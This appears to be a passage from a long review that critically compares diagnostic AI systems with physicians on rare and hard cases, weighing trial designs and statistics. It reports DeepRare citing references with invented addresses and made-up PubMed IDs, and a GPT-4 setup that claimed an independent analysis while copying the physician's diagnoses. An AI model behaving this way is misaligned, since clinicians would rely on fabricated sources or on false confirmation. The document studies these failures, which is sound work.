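The paper reports no confidence intervals or individual physicians' scores, and it doesn't state whether each physician saw every case. With 163 cases, DeepRare's top-1 recall has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 57% to 71%. The physicians' average is also uncertain, partly because another five physicians might have done better or worse. DeepRare's top-1 lead is equivalent to 16 cases, and I wouldn't rule out chance. Its top-5 lead is larger, at 21 cases, but as in the PhenoBrain study, the physicians' lists could be shorter than DeepRare's.

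The 163 cases were probably easier than the hospital's usual ones because the study excluded cases with too little information. On all 975 Xinhua test cases, DeepRare's top-1 recall was 58.3%. The exclusion presumably helped the physicians too, so it affects the scores more than the gap between DeepRare and the physicians.

DeepRare also had the advantage of a case bank that included 4,845 earlier patients from Xinhua Hospital, which the physicians could not search. On about 150 Xinhua test cases whose disease was absent from the bank, its top-1 recall was only 37%. Those cases were also harder, since DeepSeek-V3 alone scored 26% on them and 42% on the full set. Letting a program search a hospital's old records is reasonable, but a hospital without such a collection is unlikely to reach 64.4%.

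The comparison left out genetic data, which improves DeepRare's accuracy. In a separate group of 168 Xinhua patients, adding DNA variants raised its top-1 recall from 39.9% to 69.1%, while Exomiser scored 55.9% with the same data. Specialists normally order genetic tests when they suspect an inherited disease, so the 163-case comparison covered only the reasoning that comes before those tests.

As in the PhenoBrain study, every patient had a rare disease. Zhao and colleagues tried adding a screening program to separate rare diseases from common ones. In a sample where a fifth of the people had a rare disease, 84% of the people it flagged had one. If only one patient in 100 had a rare disease, that share would fall to about 17% at the same error rates.

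Zhao and colleagues present DeepRare as a "copilot" for physicians and have put it online, but they did not test physicians who could see its answers. The study therefore can't show whether physicians using DeepRare would do better or worse than DeepRare alone. They also write that DeepRare's references reduce the time physicians need to reach a decision, but they report no measurement of that time. BMJ's *Reasoning Based AI in Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026), a short comment on the study, welcomes the approach but notes that "clinical impact remains to be proven".

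### How specialists rated the references

DeepRare's references could help physicians check its reasoning and decide when to trust it. Ten rare-disease specialists rated the references in 180 randomly chosen cases, with three specialists per case. They counted a reference as accurate if it was reliable and directly relevant to DeepRare's diagnosis. The average accuracy was 95.4%.

In their abstract, Zhao and colleagues describe this as 95.4% agreement with DeepRare's "reasoning chains", but the specialists rated only the sources. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), which presents another system that cites evidence, more accurately calls the figure a reference-accuracy score.

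A high score for references doesn't mean that the diagnosis is right. On the public datasets, the correct disease was missing from DeepRare's five answers in about a third of cases. If the specialists had rejected all the references in a similar share of the 180 cases, the average would have been far below 95%, so they must have accepted many references that supported a wrong diagnosis. This makes it harder for a physician to decide whether to believe DeepRare, because a wrong answer can come with real and relevant sources.

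The specialists found that some of DeepRare's references had invented web addresses or were unrelated to the patient's disease. In one case, DeepRare missed hypophosphatasia, an inherited bone disease, and its references included a declaration on population policy and a study of head and neck cancer. Their PubMed IDs, 12345678 and 23456789, look made up. DeepRare's link check might not catch such errors, because it tests only whether a page opens, and a made-up ID can lead to a real article on something else.

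### What a list of terms leaves out

The Xinhua patients had an average of only four HPO terms each, the fewest of the nine datasets. Patients from a clinic in Hannover had 19. A specialist would normally examine the patient, ask follow-up questions and find out when each symptom began. Four terms leave out most of that, so the comparison tested how well physicians and DeepRare could diagnose from very little information. (A figure caption in the paper instead describes the input as free text, but the main text explicitly describes it as HPO terms for both.)

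Converting text into terms can also introduce errors. Five physicians reviewed the results of DeepRare's extractor on 366 records and judged 13% of them incorrect. In one record, "recurrent hypoglycemia after birth with convulsions" became hypoglycaemia and seizures. The terms no longer showed that the low blood sugar recurred or that it began after birth, both of which help narrow down the cause. In another, the extractor mislabelled an autoinflammatory syndrome as sepsis.

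Even accurate terms may not be enough to separate similar diseases. Three specialists reviewed 200 cases in which DeepRare's top five omitted the correct diagnosis. In 38.5% of them, DeepRare had found the right clinical category but could not distinguish the disease from a close mimic using HPO terms alone. In another 41%, it had weighted the findings incorrectly. In the missed hypophosphatasia case, for example, it gave too much weight to an antibody common in many conditions and too little to low alkaline phosphatase, the blood result that pointed to the disease.

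A later test suggests how much a full record can add. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) introduced RaDaR, a language model trained on written rare-disease cases, in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*. They also tested it in a randomized trial with physicians. They ran RaDaR and DeepRare on patient records from three Chinese hospitals. With the full text, RaDaR's top-5 recall was higher than DeepRare's by 34.69, 35.43 and 21.11 percentage points. They then gave RaDaR only the phenotype terms.

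| Hospital | Cases | RaDaR, full text | RaDaR, terms only | DeepRare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peking Union | 211 | 66.9% | 35.1% | 32.2% |
| Xuanwu | 35 | 72.6% | 28.6% | 37.1% |
| Xijing | 27 | 84.1% | 55.6% | 63.0% |

DeepRare's scores here come from subtracting the reported gaps from RaDaR's full-text scores. By this calculation, DeepRare got 98 of 273 cases right across the three hospitals. RaDaR got about 189 right with the full text and 99 with terms only, so nearly all of its advantage over DeepRare depended on having the text.

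The drop in RaDaR's own score is the best evidence here that the terms left out useful information, because the model and the patients stayed the same. Part of the drop may have occurred because RaDaR was trained on written cases and was less suited to lists of terms. Mao and colleagues saw no such drop when they gave GPT-4 terms that physicians had chosen by hand, so automatic extraction may be a large part of the problem. Chen and colleagues partly blame it for DeepRare's low scores.

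The comparison between the two systems is less reliable. Chen and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own model, and they could not reproduce two parts of DeepRare. PubCaseFinder was unavailable when they ran the test in May 2026, but this probably mattered little, because PubCaseFinder alone averaged only 23% top-1 recall in Zhao and colleagues' tests. The incomplete case bank is a bigger concern. Chen and colleagues had only the part that DeepRare's developers had released, which came from published case reports and did not include the Xinhua patients. In the developers' own tests, the case search added between 0 and 60 points to top-1 recall, depending on how similar the stored cases were, so it is hard to guess what the missing cases would have added at these three hospitals.

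It is also unclear whether DeepRare received the full text. If it did, its central model would have received both the text and the terms, since Zhao and colleagues designed it to keep both. But its case search and most of its other tools would still have relied on the terms, so a bad extraction could have led to a wrong diagnosis.

DeepRare's lead over the five physicians therefore applies to diagnosis from a few terms. Both would probably have done better with full records, but this study can't show which would have improved more.

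### Undiagnosed patients in Bonn

All the patients in the DeepRare comparison already had a diagnosis. In *Cracking the code*, Sendtner, Muecke and colleagues (2025) studied 100 adults at the University Hospital of Bonn who had been ill for at least six months without a diagnosis. In each case, a physician or the patient suspected a rare disease. The study appeared in the *Orphanet Journal of Rare Diseases* in November 2025, but the researchers had planned to recruit patients between October 2020 and January 2022. The AI was Isabel DDx Companion, a diagnostic tool whose first version dates from 1999, so the results provide little evidence about current language models.

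Patients filled in a questionnaire about their symptoms, earlier illnesses, medicines and laboratory results. Specialists from several fields discussed each case at a conference and recorded possible diagnoses and next steps. The researchers then entered the same information into Isabel and compared its first ten suggestions with the conference's conclusions. The specialists never saw Isabel's suggestions.

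At least one of Isabel's suggestions matched the conference's conclusions in 34 of the 100 cases. One suggestion matched in 28 cases and two matched in six. (The 28% given in the abstract is the share of cases with exactly one match.) Isabel's ranking was somewhat informative, as 5.8% of the suggestions it labelled "more likely" matched, compared with 2.7% of those it labelled "likely".

The study found that Isabel and the specialists disagreed, but it could not show who was more accurate, although the paper's subtitle calls it a "head-to-head comparison". Data rules prevented the researchers from following the patients up, so they had no confirmed diagnoses and used the specialists' conclusions as the standard. If Isabel had found a disease that the specialists missed, the study would have counted it as a mismatch.

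Sendtner and colleagues suggest that Isabel performed poorly because nobody had filtered the input. On average, patients reported seven symptoms, some of which may have been unrelated to the main illness, and had less than one examination finding. The researchers did not rerun Isabel with clinician-filtered input, so their explanation is untested, but it is plausible and could also apply to newer systems.

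## Microsoft's MAI-DxO and general physicians on hard published cases

PhenoBrain and DeepRare ranked diseases using findings that someone else had already collected. On 22 October 2026, Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* a study in which the diagnostician also had to collect the findings, by asking questions and ordering tests. Their system, the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), correctly diagnosed about 83% of 304 difficult cases. General physicians who could look things up were correct about 36% of the time. The physicians did not see MAI-DxO's answers, so this is another comparison of AI alone with physicians working without its help.

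### How the task works

The 304 cases are Massachusetts General Hospital case records published for teaching in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). *SDBench*, the project page for the study, explains how Nori, Daswani and colleagues turned each article into an exercise. The diagnostician, a physician or an AI, starts with a short summary that does not reveal the diagnosis. At each turn, the diagnostician can ask a question, order a test or commit to a diagnosis. A language model called the gatekeeper has the full article and reveals only what the diagnostician asks for. Each test adds its estimated price to the cost of the case.

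If the article doesn't include a test result, the gatekeeper makes up a realistic one. Otherwise, a missing result could suggest that the hospital never ran the test, and so that the test probably didn't settle the diagnosis. A second language model, the judge, scores the final diagnosis from 1 to 5 against the published one. Scores of 4 and 5 count as correct, so accuracy here is close to top-1 recall but allows some near misses.

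*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), a preprint of the study, includes a transcript of one case, which the researchers ran on the day NEJM published it. A 63-year-old woman had breathlessness and swelling, and scans showed thickened tissue around her heart, blood vessels and kidneys. After three rounds of questions, MAI-DxO's leading diagnosis was IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder that can cause such thickening. It ordered an inexpensive blood test for IgG4, which came back normal. Its leading diagnosis then became Erdheim-Chester disease, a very rare disorder in which immune cells called histiocytes build up in the tissues, and it ordered a biopsy and X-rays of the leg bones. Both results fitted that diagnosis.

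The gatekeeper had made up those three results, based on the full article. Real results are often less clear, and a biopsy needle can miss the abnormal tissue. The physicians had the same advantage because they used the same gatekeeper, but the exercise was probably easier than real practice for anyone who thought of the right test.

### Five roles played by one model

MAI-DxO makes one language model play five physicians who discuss the case before each step. DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) describes their jobs. Dr. Hypothesis ranks the three most likely diagnoses and updates the list as results arrive. Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests per round that would help distinguish between the leading diagnoses. Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. Dr. Stewardship suggests cheaper tests that would give the same information and can veto an expensive test that would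 add little. The fifth physician checks the reasoning for contradictions.

The *Science* paper illustrates this with a patient who had been falling for months and had weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and missing teeth. Without the five roles, GPT-5 focused on nerve disorders, ordered a series of tests and attributed the symptoms to a combination of causes. With the roles, MAI-DxO connected the bleeding gums and missing teeth with the patient's gastric bypass, which can reduce the absorption of nutrients, and a diet with little fruit. It identified scurvy, which is caused by a lack of vitamin C, as a possible cause and confirmed it with a blood test.

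A nerve disorder could explain the falls and weak legs but not the gums. Dr. Challenger's job is to point out such unexplained findings before the panel settles on a diagnosis. The researchers noticed that without the roles, GPT-5 and the earlier OpenAI model o3 sometimes stuck with their first idea, the same anchoring that affects physicians.

The scurvy case makes the roles look more important than they are on average. In the preprint, o3 alone scored 78.6% on the 304 cases and MAI-DxO with o3 scored 81.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The roles cut the average cost of tests from $7,850 to $4,735 per case, and they improved accuracy more for weaker models. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) reports that much of the improvement in the *Science* version also came from better underlying models, with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 performing best. MAI-DxO would therefore probably keep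 most of its lead over physicians without the five roles.

### How much looking things up helped

The preprint included 21 physicians from the United States and the United Kingdom, with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. The researchers told them not to use search engines, language models or other online sources. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* adds that they could not consult textbooks or colleagues. The physicians averaged 19.9%, and the best reached 41%.

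The *Science* version includes physicians who could use textbooks and internet search. Their accuracy was 36%, compared with 22% for physicians without references, according to 박 (2026) in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*.

| | 2025 preprint | *Science*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO | 79.9% to 85.5%, depending on settings | 83% |
| Generalists without references | 19.9% | 22% |
| Generalists with references | not tested | 36% |

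The physicians' headline score rose from 19.9% to 36% between the two versions. In the *Science* version, physicians with access to references scored about 14 points higher than those without, so references probably explain most of the 16-point rise, provided that the two groups had similar physicians and cases. The remaining two points could easily come from a different mix of physicians or cases, or from chance. References closed a little under a quarter of the 61-point gap between MAI-DxO and physicians without them.

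The specialists in the PhenoBrain study gained only four points from references, but they were diagnosing diseases from their own field. Generalists would plausibly gain more, since a generalist with an NEJM case may be reading about the disease for the first time.

Some of the 14 points may have come from physicians finding the published answers. The researchers had originally banned search because the NEJM cases are online, and a physician who typed in a few unusual findings might have found the article containing the diagnosis. Physicians without references missed 78% of cases, so if those with search found the article in one attempt in ten, that could have added nearly eight points, over half of the gain. The preprint also mentions that some search engines display AI-written summaries. A physician who reads one has had some help from AI, even if the study counts them as unaided.

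The preprint's comparison was also uneven because MAI-DxO's headline scores covered all 304 cases, while the physicians worked only on the 56 most recent, completing about 36 each. This didn't favour MAI-DxO, which in one standard setting scored 83.9% on those 56 cases and 81.9% on all 304.

The researchers also asked those physicians to complete as many cases as possible during the study period, and they spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. More time might have helped, but it seems unlikely to have closed a gap of about 60 points.

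### More ordinary emergency cases

Nori and colleagues also built cases from MIMIC, a collection of de-identified hospital records, covering common reasons for emergency visits in the United States. 박 reports that MAI-DxO was 80% accurate on these cases and physicians were 47% accurate. The gap was 33 points, compared with 47 on the NEJM cases, because physicians did better, as one would expect with more familiar conditions, and MAI-DxO did slightly worse.

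This could be because the hospital records are less complete than a journal article, because their final diagnoses are less certain, or because the underlying models had seen some of the NEJM cases in training. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO's gains were limited in emergency situations. Given MAI-DxO's 33-point lead over physicians, these are presumably gains over the same language model without the five roles.

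### What the gap means for rare diseases

박's headline describes MAI-DxO as 3.7 times as accurate as physicians in rare diseases and emergencies. That ratio divides MAI-DxO's 83% accuracy by the 22% that physicians scored without references on the NEJM cases. NEJM picks these cases because they are difficult and instructive, not as a sample of rare diseases. Some, like the woman with suspected Erdheim-Chester disease, involve a condition that very few physicians ever meet. Others involve a known problem in an unexpected setting, such as a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal who had drunk hand sanitiser. The 83% therefore measures accuracy on hard cases, and MAI-DxO's accuracy on the rare diseases among them could be higher or lower.

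The choice of physicians matters more, because in practice a general physician would send most of these patients to a specialist or a team of specialists, and the study included neither, as IT之家 points out. A generalist who correctly recognised that a patient needed a haematologist but could not name the disease scored zero. Teams of physicians at Massachusetts General Hospital had made the published diagnoses. The 36% measures what one generalist can do alone at a screen, and a hospital would do far better with the same patients.

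The studies that recruited specialists found much smaller gaps. In top-1 accuracy, PhenoBrain led specialists who could use references by about five points and DeepRare led specialists by about ten, compared with MAI-DxO's 47-point lead over general physicians. The systems, cases and inputs also differed, so the use of specialists may not explain all of the difference, but it probably explains a good part of it.

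The researchers say in the preprint that they chose generalists because the cases come from so many branches of medicine, and argue that no one doctor could be expected to master them all. They see the AI as combining a generalist's range with a specialist's depth, and ask whether future studies should compare such systems with individual physicians or with whole hospital teams. They also suggest that the results matter most for clinicians in remote or poorly equipped places, who may have no specialist to call.

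This is a reasonable defence of recruiting generalists, but if no single doctor could be expected to solve these cases, outscoring single doctors shows little about how MAI-DxO compares with the care the patients would eventually receive. For rare diseases, the comparison is more useful for the stage before referral, when the patient usually sees a generalist. A system that suggests Erdheim-Chester disease after a few questions could help at that stage, even if a specialist would have recognised the disease immediately.

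At that stage, though, most patients don't have a rare disease, and the NEJM cases include no one who is healthy or has a harmless condition. The researchers acknowledge that they could not measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a serious disease in someone who didn't have one. A system that has learned to look for unusual explanations could send many people for unnecessary biopsies. The emergency cases are closer to ordinary practice, but 80% accuracy doesn't measure how harmful the wrong answers would have been.

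Contamination is also a concern, because NEJM has published these cases and models may have trained on them despite the paywall. In the preprint, the researchers checked for this by setting aside the 56 cases from 2024 and 2025, most of which appeared after the tested models' training data ended. MAI-DxO did about as well on them as on the 248 older cases. Its designers had not used the 56 cases while developing the system, so the result also counts against the idea that they had tuned it to particular cases.

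That is good evidence for the models of 2025. It is weaker for GPT-5.5, a later model whose training data could include articles from those years, so the same check would need newer cases. Models are less likely to have learned the emergency records, because MIMIC is available only to approved users who have completed training and signed a data agreement, and MAI-DxO still scored 80% on them. Memorised cases may have raised the 83% score somewhat, but they are unlikely to explain most of a 47-point lead.

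### OpenAI's o1 models and 76 emergency patients

*Science* published another comparison of AI and physicians on 30 April 2026, by Brodeur and colleagues at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They tested models from OpenAI's o1 series, which includes the o1-preview model used in the Barcelona study of paediatric cases. According to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), o1 consistently outperformed physicians on a range of reasoning tasks, including 76 real emergency cases.

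Brodeur and colleagues' earlier preprint also used NEJM conference cases, but the researchers gave the model the patient's presentation all at once, so it did not have to decide what to ask first. The model then listed possible diagnoses and the best next test. Brodeur's team also used cases from NEJM Healer, a training platform. The Microsoft researchers consider these cases much easier than the conference cases.

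The emergency patients are the more useful addition, because no journal editor had selected them as puzzles. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a patient with a blood clot in the lungs who improved and then got worse. The medical team suspected that the medication wasn't working. The AI instead connected the new symptoms with a history of lupus in the patient's records, and was right. Lupus is an immune disease that can inflame the heart.

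With only 76 patients, a small lead could be due to chance. Emergency patients mostly have common conditions, so the result is stronger evidence about everyday diagnosis than about rare diseases. epocrates suggests that such models may already give good second opinions, especially early in care, when information is limited. It recommends using them to supplement physicians' judgment until researchers have tested them on new patients during their care.

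The claim was more modest by the time it was published. The 2024 preprint was titled *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, but the title of the *Science* article, as cited by M3 Global Research, does not include the word "superhuman".

A second opinion helps only if the physician uses it well, and Brodeur and colleagues did not test physicians who could see o1's answers. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the MAI-DxO simulation did not establish any effect on patients' outcomes. Microsoft now plans to study MAI-DxO with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess, and Begeek reports that the study will compare its recommendations with those of physicians. The study can show whether physicians using MAI-DxO do better or worse than MAI-DxO alone only if some of them see its recommendations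 before they decide.

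## The GPT-4 trials: doctors with a chatbot below the chatbot alone

Two years before the MAI-DxO study appeared in *Science*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 American physicians to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4, in a trial reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4, 74% for physicians without it and 92% for GPT-4 alone. The researchers had not selected the cases for rare diseases, so the trial can't show how large the gap would be for those. The result surprised the researchers, and people still cite it in arguments about whether physicians should supervise diagnostic AI.

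### Six cases in an hour

The physicians came from three university hospital systems. Twenty-six had finished their training and 24 were still residents. Nearly all worked in internal medicine. Half could use GPT-4 through ChatGPT as well as their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate. The other half had only the usual resources. Each physician had an hour for up to six cases, and together they completed 244.

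The cases came from a set of 105, drawn from real patients, that researchers have used since the 1990s but deliberately never published, so GPT-4 was very unlikely to have been trained on them. Four physicians on the team picked the six cases, avoiding simple ones and "exceedingly rare cases". They also replaced terms that would give the answer away. For example, they changed "livedo reticularis" to a purple, red, lacy rash.

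The Star's *AI chatbots defeated doctors at diagnosing illness* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times article, describes the one case the team released. A 76-year-old man had severe pain in his lower back, buttocks and calves when he walked. It began a few days after doctors widened one of his coronary arteries with a balloon. He felt feverish, and blood tests showed new anaemia and a build-up of waste that the kidneys normally clear. The correct diagnosis was cholesterol embolism, in which pieces of cholesterol break off from an artery wall and block other vessels.

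For each case, physicians filled in a grid, which two graders marked without knowing who had written it. The grid was worth 19 points:

| Part of the answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Three plausible diagnoses | 3 |
| Findings that support each diagnosis | 6 |
| Findings that count against each diagnosis | 6 |
| Final diagnosis | 2 |
| Next steps, such as tests | 2 |

The percentages are shares of these points, so they aren't comparable with top-1 recall. The final diagnosis is worth only about a tenth of the total. A physician who named the right disease but wrote nothing under "findings against" could score at most 13 points, or 68%. GPT-4 alone scored about three points higher than the physicians who used it. In principle, that gap could come entirely from the explanations.

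After adjusting for differences between physicians and cases, Goh and colleagues estimated that access to GPT-4 added two percentage points to physicians' scores, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, rightly treats this as a null finding, not as evidence that GPT-4 makes no difference. For the final diagnosis alone, the odds of an at least partly correct answer were 1.9 times as high with GPT-4, but the interval ran from 0.9 to 4.0. GPT-4 may have helped physicians name the disease, but the trial was too small to be sure.

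Stanford HAI's *Can AI Improve Medical Diagnostic Accuracy?* (2024) reports that physicians with ChatGPT finished each case more than a minute faster, and quotes Goh saying that the time savings alone could justify using it. Goh's conclusion was premature because the confidence interval for the time difference ran from 195 seconds faster to 31 seconds slower.

### Where the 92% came from

The researchers wrote the prompt for the AI-alone condition and refined it over several attempts, following published advice on prompt design. A physician on the team entered the same prompt with each full case and its questions, and left GPT-4's answers unchanged. The researchers ran each of the six cases three times in separate sessions, and the graders marked the 18 answers blind, mixed in with the physicians' answers.

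The comparison with GPT-4 alone was a secondary analysis, not a third arm of the trial. Random assignment makes the groups of physicians similar, so a difference in their scores is probably due to the tool. The AI-alone condition had no physicians to assign. It consisted of one model and one carefully developed prompt, and the statistical analysis treated its three runs as three attempts by a single participant. The 92% therefore measures what GPT-4 could do when a researcher prompted it well, whereas the physicians had no training in prompting. If the researchers refined the prompt on the same six cases, the score would also somewhat overstate GPT-4's ability.

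Goh and colleagues report that GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than physicians without it, with an interval from 2 to 30. In their discussion, they say that GPT-4 alone did significantly better than both groups of physicians, but their results give no interval for the more surprising comparison, with physicians who used GPT-4.

Six cases are too few to measure such gaps precisely. Brodeur and colleagues later gave the same six cases to o1-preview for their preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), and compared its score with those from Goh's trial. Its median score was 97%, about 20 points above the median for physicians with GPT-4. The estimated lead was 18.6 points, but the confidence interval ran from −2.0 to 39.3, so the difference was not statistically significant.

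Writing in *JAMA* in August 2026, Emanuel and colleagues still compared the 92% with the 76% to argue that AI alone may soon provide better care than physicians who use AI, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). epocrates notes that nearly all their evidence comes from written cases and simulated tasks, and that two of the four authors have commercial interests in autonomous care.

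### Why the physicians with GPT-4 didn't score higher

Goh and colleagues had saved the physicians' conversations with GPT-4. Jonathan Chen, the trial's senior author, later told the New York Times that physicians had used GPT-4 "like a search engine", asking, for example, whether cirrhosis is a risk factor for cancer. Only a fraction had realised they could paste in the whole case and ask for a complete answer.

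Siden, Kerman and colleagues (2025), in *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots*, tested whether the way physicians used the chatbot lowered their scores. Three physicians read the saved conversations and sorted 95 completed cases by how much of the case the participant had given GPT-4. Some participants pasted the whole case, some pasted sections, some wrote a summary and some asked only short questions. Pasting the whole case and asking short questions were the two most common approaches. The team did the same for 158 cases from a second trial, on treatment decisions.

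Siden and colleagues expected physicians who gave GPT-4 more information to score higher, but found no such pattern in either trial. This counts against the search-engine explanation, though not decisively, because physicians chose their own approach. If they pasted in the whole case mainly when they were stuck, the difficulty of those cases could have hidden the benefit of pasting. The team also didn't check how good GPT-4's replies were, and couldn't reliably classify the instructions physicians gave with the case. A better prompt might therefore still explain part of the gap, as Goh and colleagues suggested.

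Interviews with 22 physicians, who tried three of the cases, help explain why a physician would withhold information from the chatbot. One assumed the full case would "overwhelm ChatGPT". Another wrote summaries to avoid feeling that they were outsourcing all the thinking.

Adam Rodman, another of the trial's researchers, gave a different account after reading the conversations. He told the New York Times that physicians tended to keep their own diagnosis when GPT-4 pointed out something that didn't fit it. This would be anchoring, and also under-reliance in cases where GPT-4 was right. His account is plausible, but he gave no count of how often this happened. The trial collected only one answer per case, after physicians had the chance to use GPT-4, so the scores can't show who started with a different diagnosis or who changed their mind. Stanford HAI states that many physicians disagreed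 with GPT-4's diagnosis or didn't take it into account, but it infers this from the gap in scores, so its statement isn't independent evidence of what caused the gap.

Chen also suggested to Stanford HAI that once people feel they have the diagnosis, they don't spend time writing out the reasons. Twelve of the 19 points were for reasons, and the physicians had an hour for six cases, so this could have lowered their scores a great deal. A physician who agreed with everything GPT-4 wrote but typed out only half of it would lose points. Nobody has tested how much of the gap this accounts for.

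### The second trial: AI first or physician first

Some of the same researchers then adapted GPT-4 to work with physicians and tested it on the same six cases with the same 19-point grid. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2026) reports the results. Without retraining the model, the researchers gave it a long set of standing instructions to analyse the case independently, then make a table showing where it and the physician agreed and disagreed, with a short critique of each diagnosis. The physician could then discuss the case with it.

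The trial included 70 physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, between December 2024 and January 2025. The researchers randomly assigned them to use the AI either before or after answering. In the AI-first arm, 27 physicians pasted in the case and saw the AI's analysis before they answered, and the comparison table was optional. In the AI-second arm, 43 physicians answered with their usual resources, then pasted in the case with their answers, saw the AI's analysis and the table, and kept or revised their answers.

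Physicians in the AI-first arm averaged 85%, and those in the AI-second arm averaged 82%. The control score of 75% came from the AI-second physicians' own answers before they consulted the AI. Their seven-point gain is therefore a before-and-after comparison, and some of it could come from taking a second look at the case. The AI-first arm's lead over the control score was 9.9 points, with an interval from 4.7 to 15. This result is less open to the same objection because it compares two randomly assigned groups.

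The AI-second arm also provides some evidence on Chen's suggestion about unwritten reasons. After physicians saw the AI's analysis, their total score on the grid rose by about 1.3 points. About 0.6 of a point came from the four-point part for the final diagnosis and next steps, so nearly half of the gain came from better decisions. The rest came from the lists of diagnoses and the findings for and against them.

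With the AI, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, stayed the same in 83 and fell in 12. One physician noticed that the AI's output described a patient as having a fever when the recorded temperature was 99.6 °F (37.6 °C), below the usual cut-off for a fever. At least 96% of physicians in each arm said that seeing the AI's recommendations had made them more confident in their list of diagnoses.

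The AI-first arm scored three points higher overall than the other arm, with an interval from −1.7 to 7.6. The trial had enough cases to detect a difference of ten points, so it could easily have missed a difference of three. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first arm scored 8.9 percentage points higher (interval 1.1 to 16), or about a third of a point out of four. This was one of several secondary comparisons, so it is more a reason to test the effect of order again than to adopt either order.

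### How the physician's view changes the AI's

A second opinion is most useful if it is independent. Everett and colleagues told the AI to finish its own analysis before considering the physician's answers, but the person running the sessions noticed that it didn't seem to. The team then checked a sample from two of the six cases, counting how often the AI's supposedly independent list of five diagnoses included all three of the physician's initial ones. This happened in 48% of 29 analyses when the AI had already received the physician's answers, and in 3% when it had analysed the same cases without them.

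So the AI was anchoring on the physician. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis and the sample was small, but an increase from one case in 29 to 14 is hard to attribute to chance. The increase doesn't show that the AI's answers got worse, since copying a good list wouldn't make them worse. But a physician who sees the AI list the same diseases may take this as confirmation, when the AI has partly repeated what the physician told it.

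Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured how a clinician's list of possible diagnoses affects a model's accuracy. They ran 21 versions and settings of eight models on 61 NEJM cases. Each model analysed a case alone, then with a list that included the correct diagnosis, and then with a list that left it out. The researchers prepared the lists, so no physicians took part. When the supplied list included the correct diagnosis, the share of cases in which the model also listed it rose by an average of 20.4 percentage points, partly because the model could copy it. When the supplied list left it out, that share fell by an average of 5.4 points.

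Losses varied widely around the average. GPT-4o, an updated version of GPT-4, lost 29.8 points. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points when it answered without step-by-step reasoning, but only 1.7 to 4.4 at higher reasoning settings, and Gemini 3 Pro at its high setting lost nothing. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure also recovered accuracy in the three models the team tried it on. The effect in Everett's trial may therefore be much weaker with current models.

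A clinician's wrong diagnosis can still mislead models, though. In *ROUNDS* (November 2026), Fang, Chen and colleagues gave seven models 1,035 cases and then suggested a wrong diagnosis, attributing it either to experienced clinicians or to neighbours with no medical training. Every model was less accurate when the suggestion came from clinicians than when it came from neighbours, by 4.6 to 38.2 points. In a stricter check with GPT-5-mini that changed only the description of the source, accuracy was 64.9% with clinicians and 71.8% with neighbours. Most of the seven were small or specialised medical models, and GPT-5-mini ran with minimal reasoning, so stronger systems may resist better.

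The test with the misleading list is more relevant to rare diseases. A physician who has never seen a disease will probably leave it off the list, and an AI that starts from that list is then less likely to add it. The physician can avoid this problem by asking the AI before telling it what they suspect, but they may then anchor on the AI's answer.

### What changing the workflow achieved

Side by side, the two trials look like a problem and its solution:

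| | Goh and colleagues (medians) | Everett and colleagues (means) |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians with usual resources | 74% | 75% |
| Physicians with GPT-4 | 76% | 85% (AI first), 82% (AI second) |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% | 87% |

Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement to tailoring GPT-4 for collaboration, because the physicians' starting score and the AI's own score had barely changed. But the trials also differed in other ways. In the first, 16% of physicians used such chatbots at least weekly, compared with 39% in the second. A facilitator in the second trial showed everyone how to paste in the case, and the procedure required them to consult the AI, which physicians in the first trial could ignore.

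Any of these could have raised scores, and because the second trial had no group using ordinary ChatGPT, their effects can't be separated from that of the custom instructions. The comparison table is an especially doubtful explanation, since it was optional for the AI-first physicians, who did at least as well as the others. The trial supports the conclusion that physicians who gave the AI the whole case and read its analysis did better on these cases than physicians with the usual resources.

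It is less clear how close the physicians came to the AI alone. To score the AI, the graders marked 30 of its initial answers from the AI-first arm, five for each case. The abstract reports a score of 90%, which appears to be the median of 89.5% rounded up, but the physicians' 85% and 82% are means. The AI's mean was 87%, two and five points above theirs. The marking also involved some guesswork, because the AI suggested seven next steps without ranking them and the graders counted the first three.

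Everett and colleagues found no significant difference between physicians with AI and the AI alone (p = 0.20), but this doesn't show that they were equally good. To show that, the researchers would have had to decide beforehand what gap would be small enough to ignore, say three points, and then collect enough data to rule out anything larger. The interval for the difference between the two arms was more than nine points wide, with 108 cases in one and 146 in the other. A comparison with the AI alone is unlikely to be much more precise, because it includes only 30 AI answers to six cases. Physicians using the new workflow could therefore still have been several points worse than the AI. Neither arm scored higher than the AI, so the trial also provides no evidence of complementarity.

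## Forty rare orthopaedic diseases: correct advice that doctors did not take

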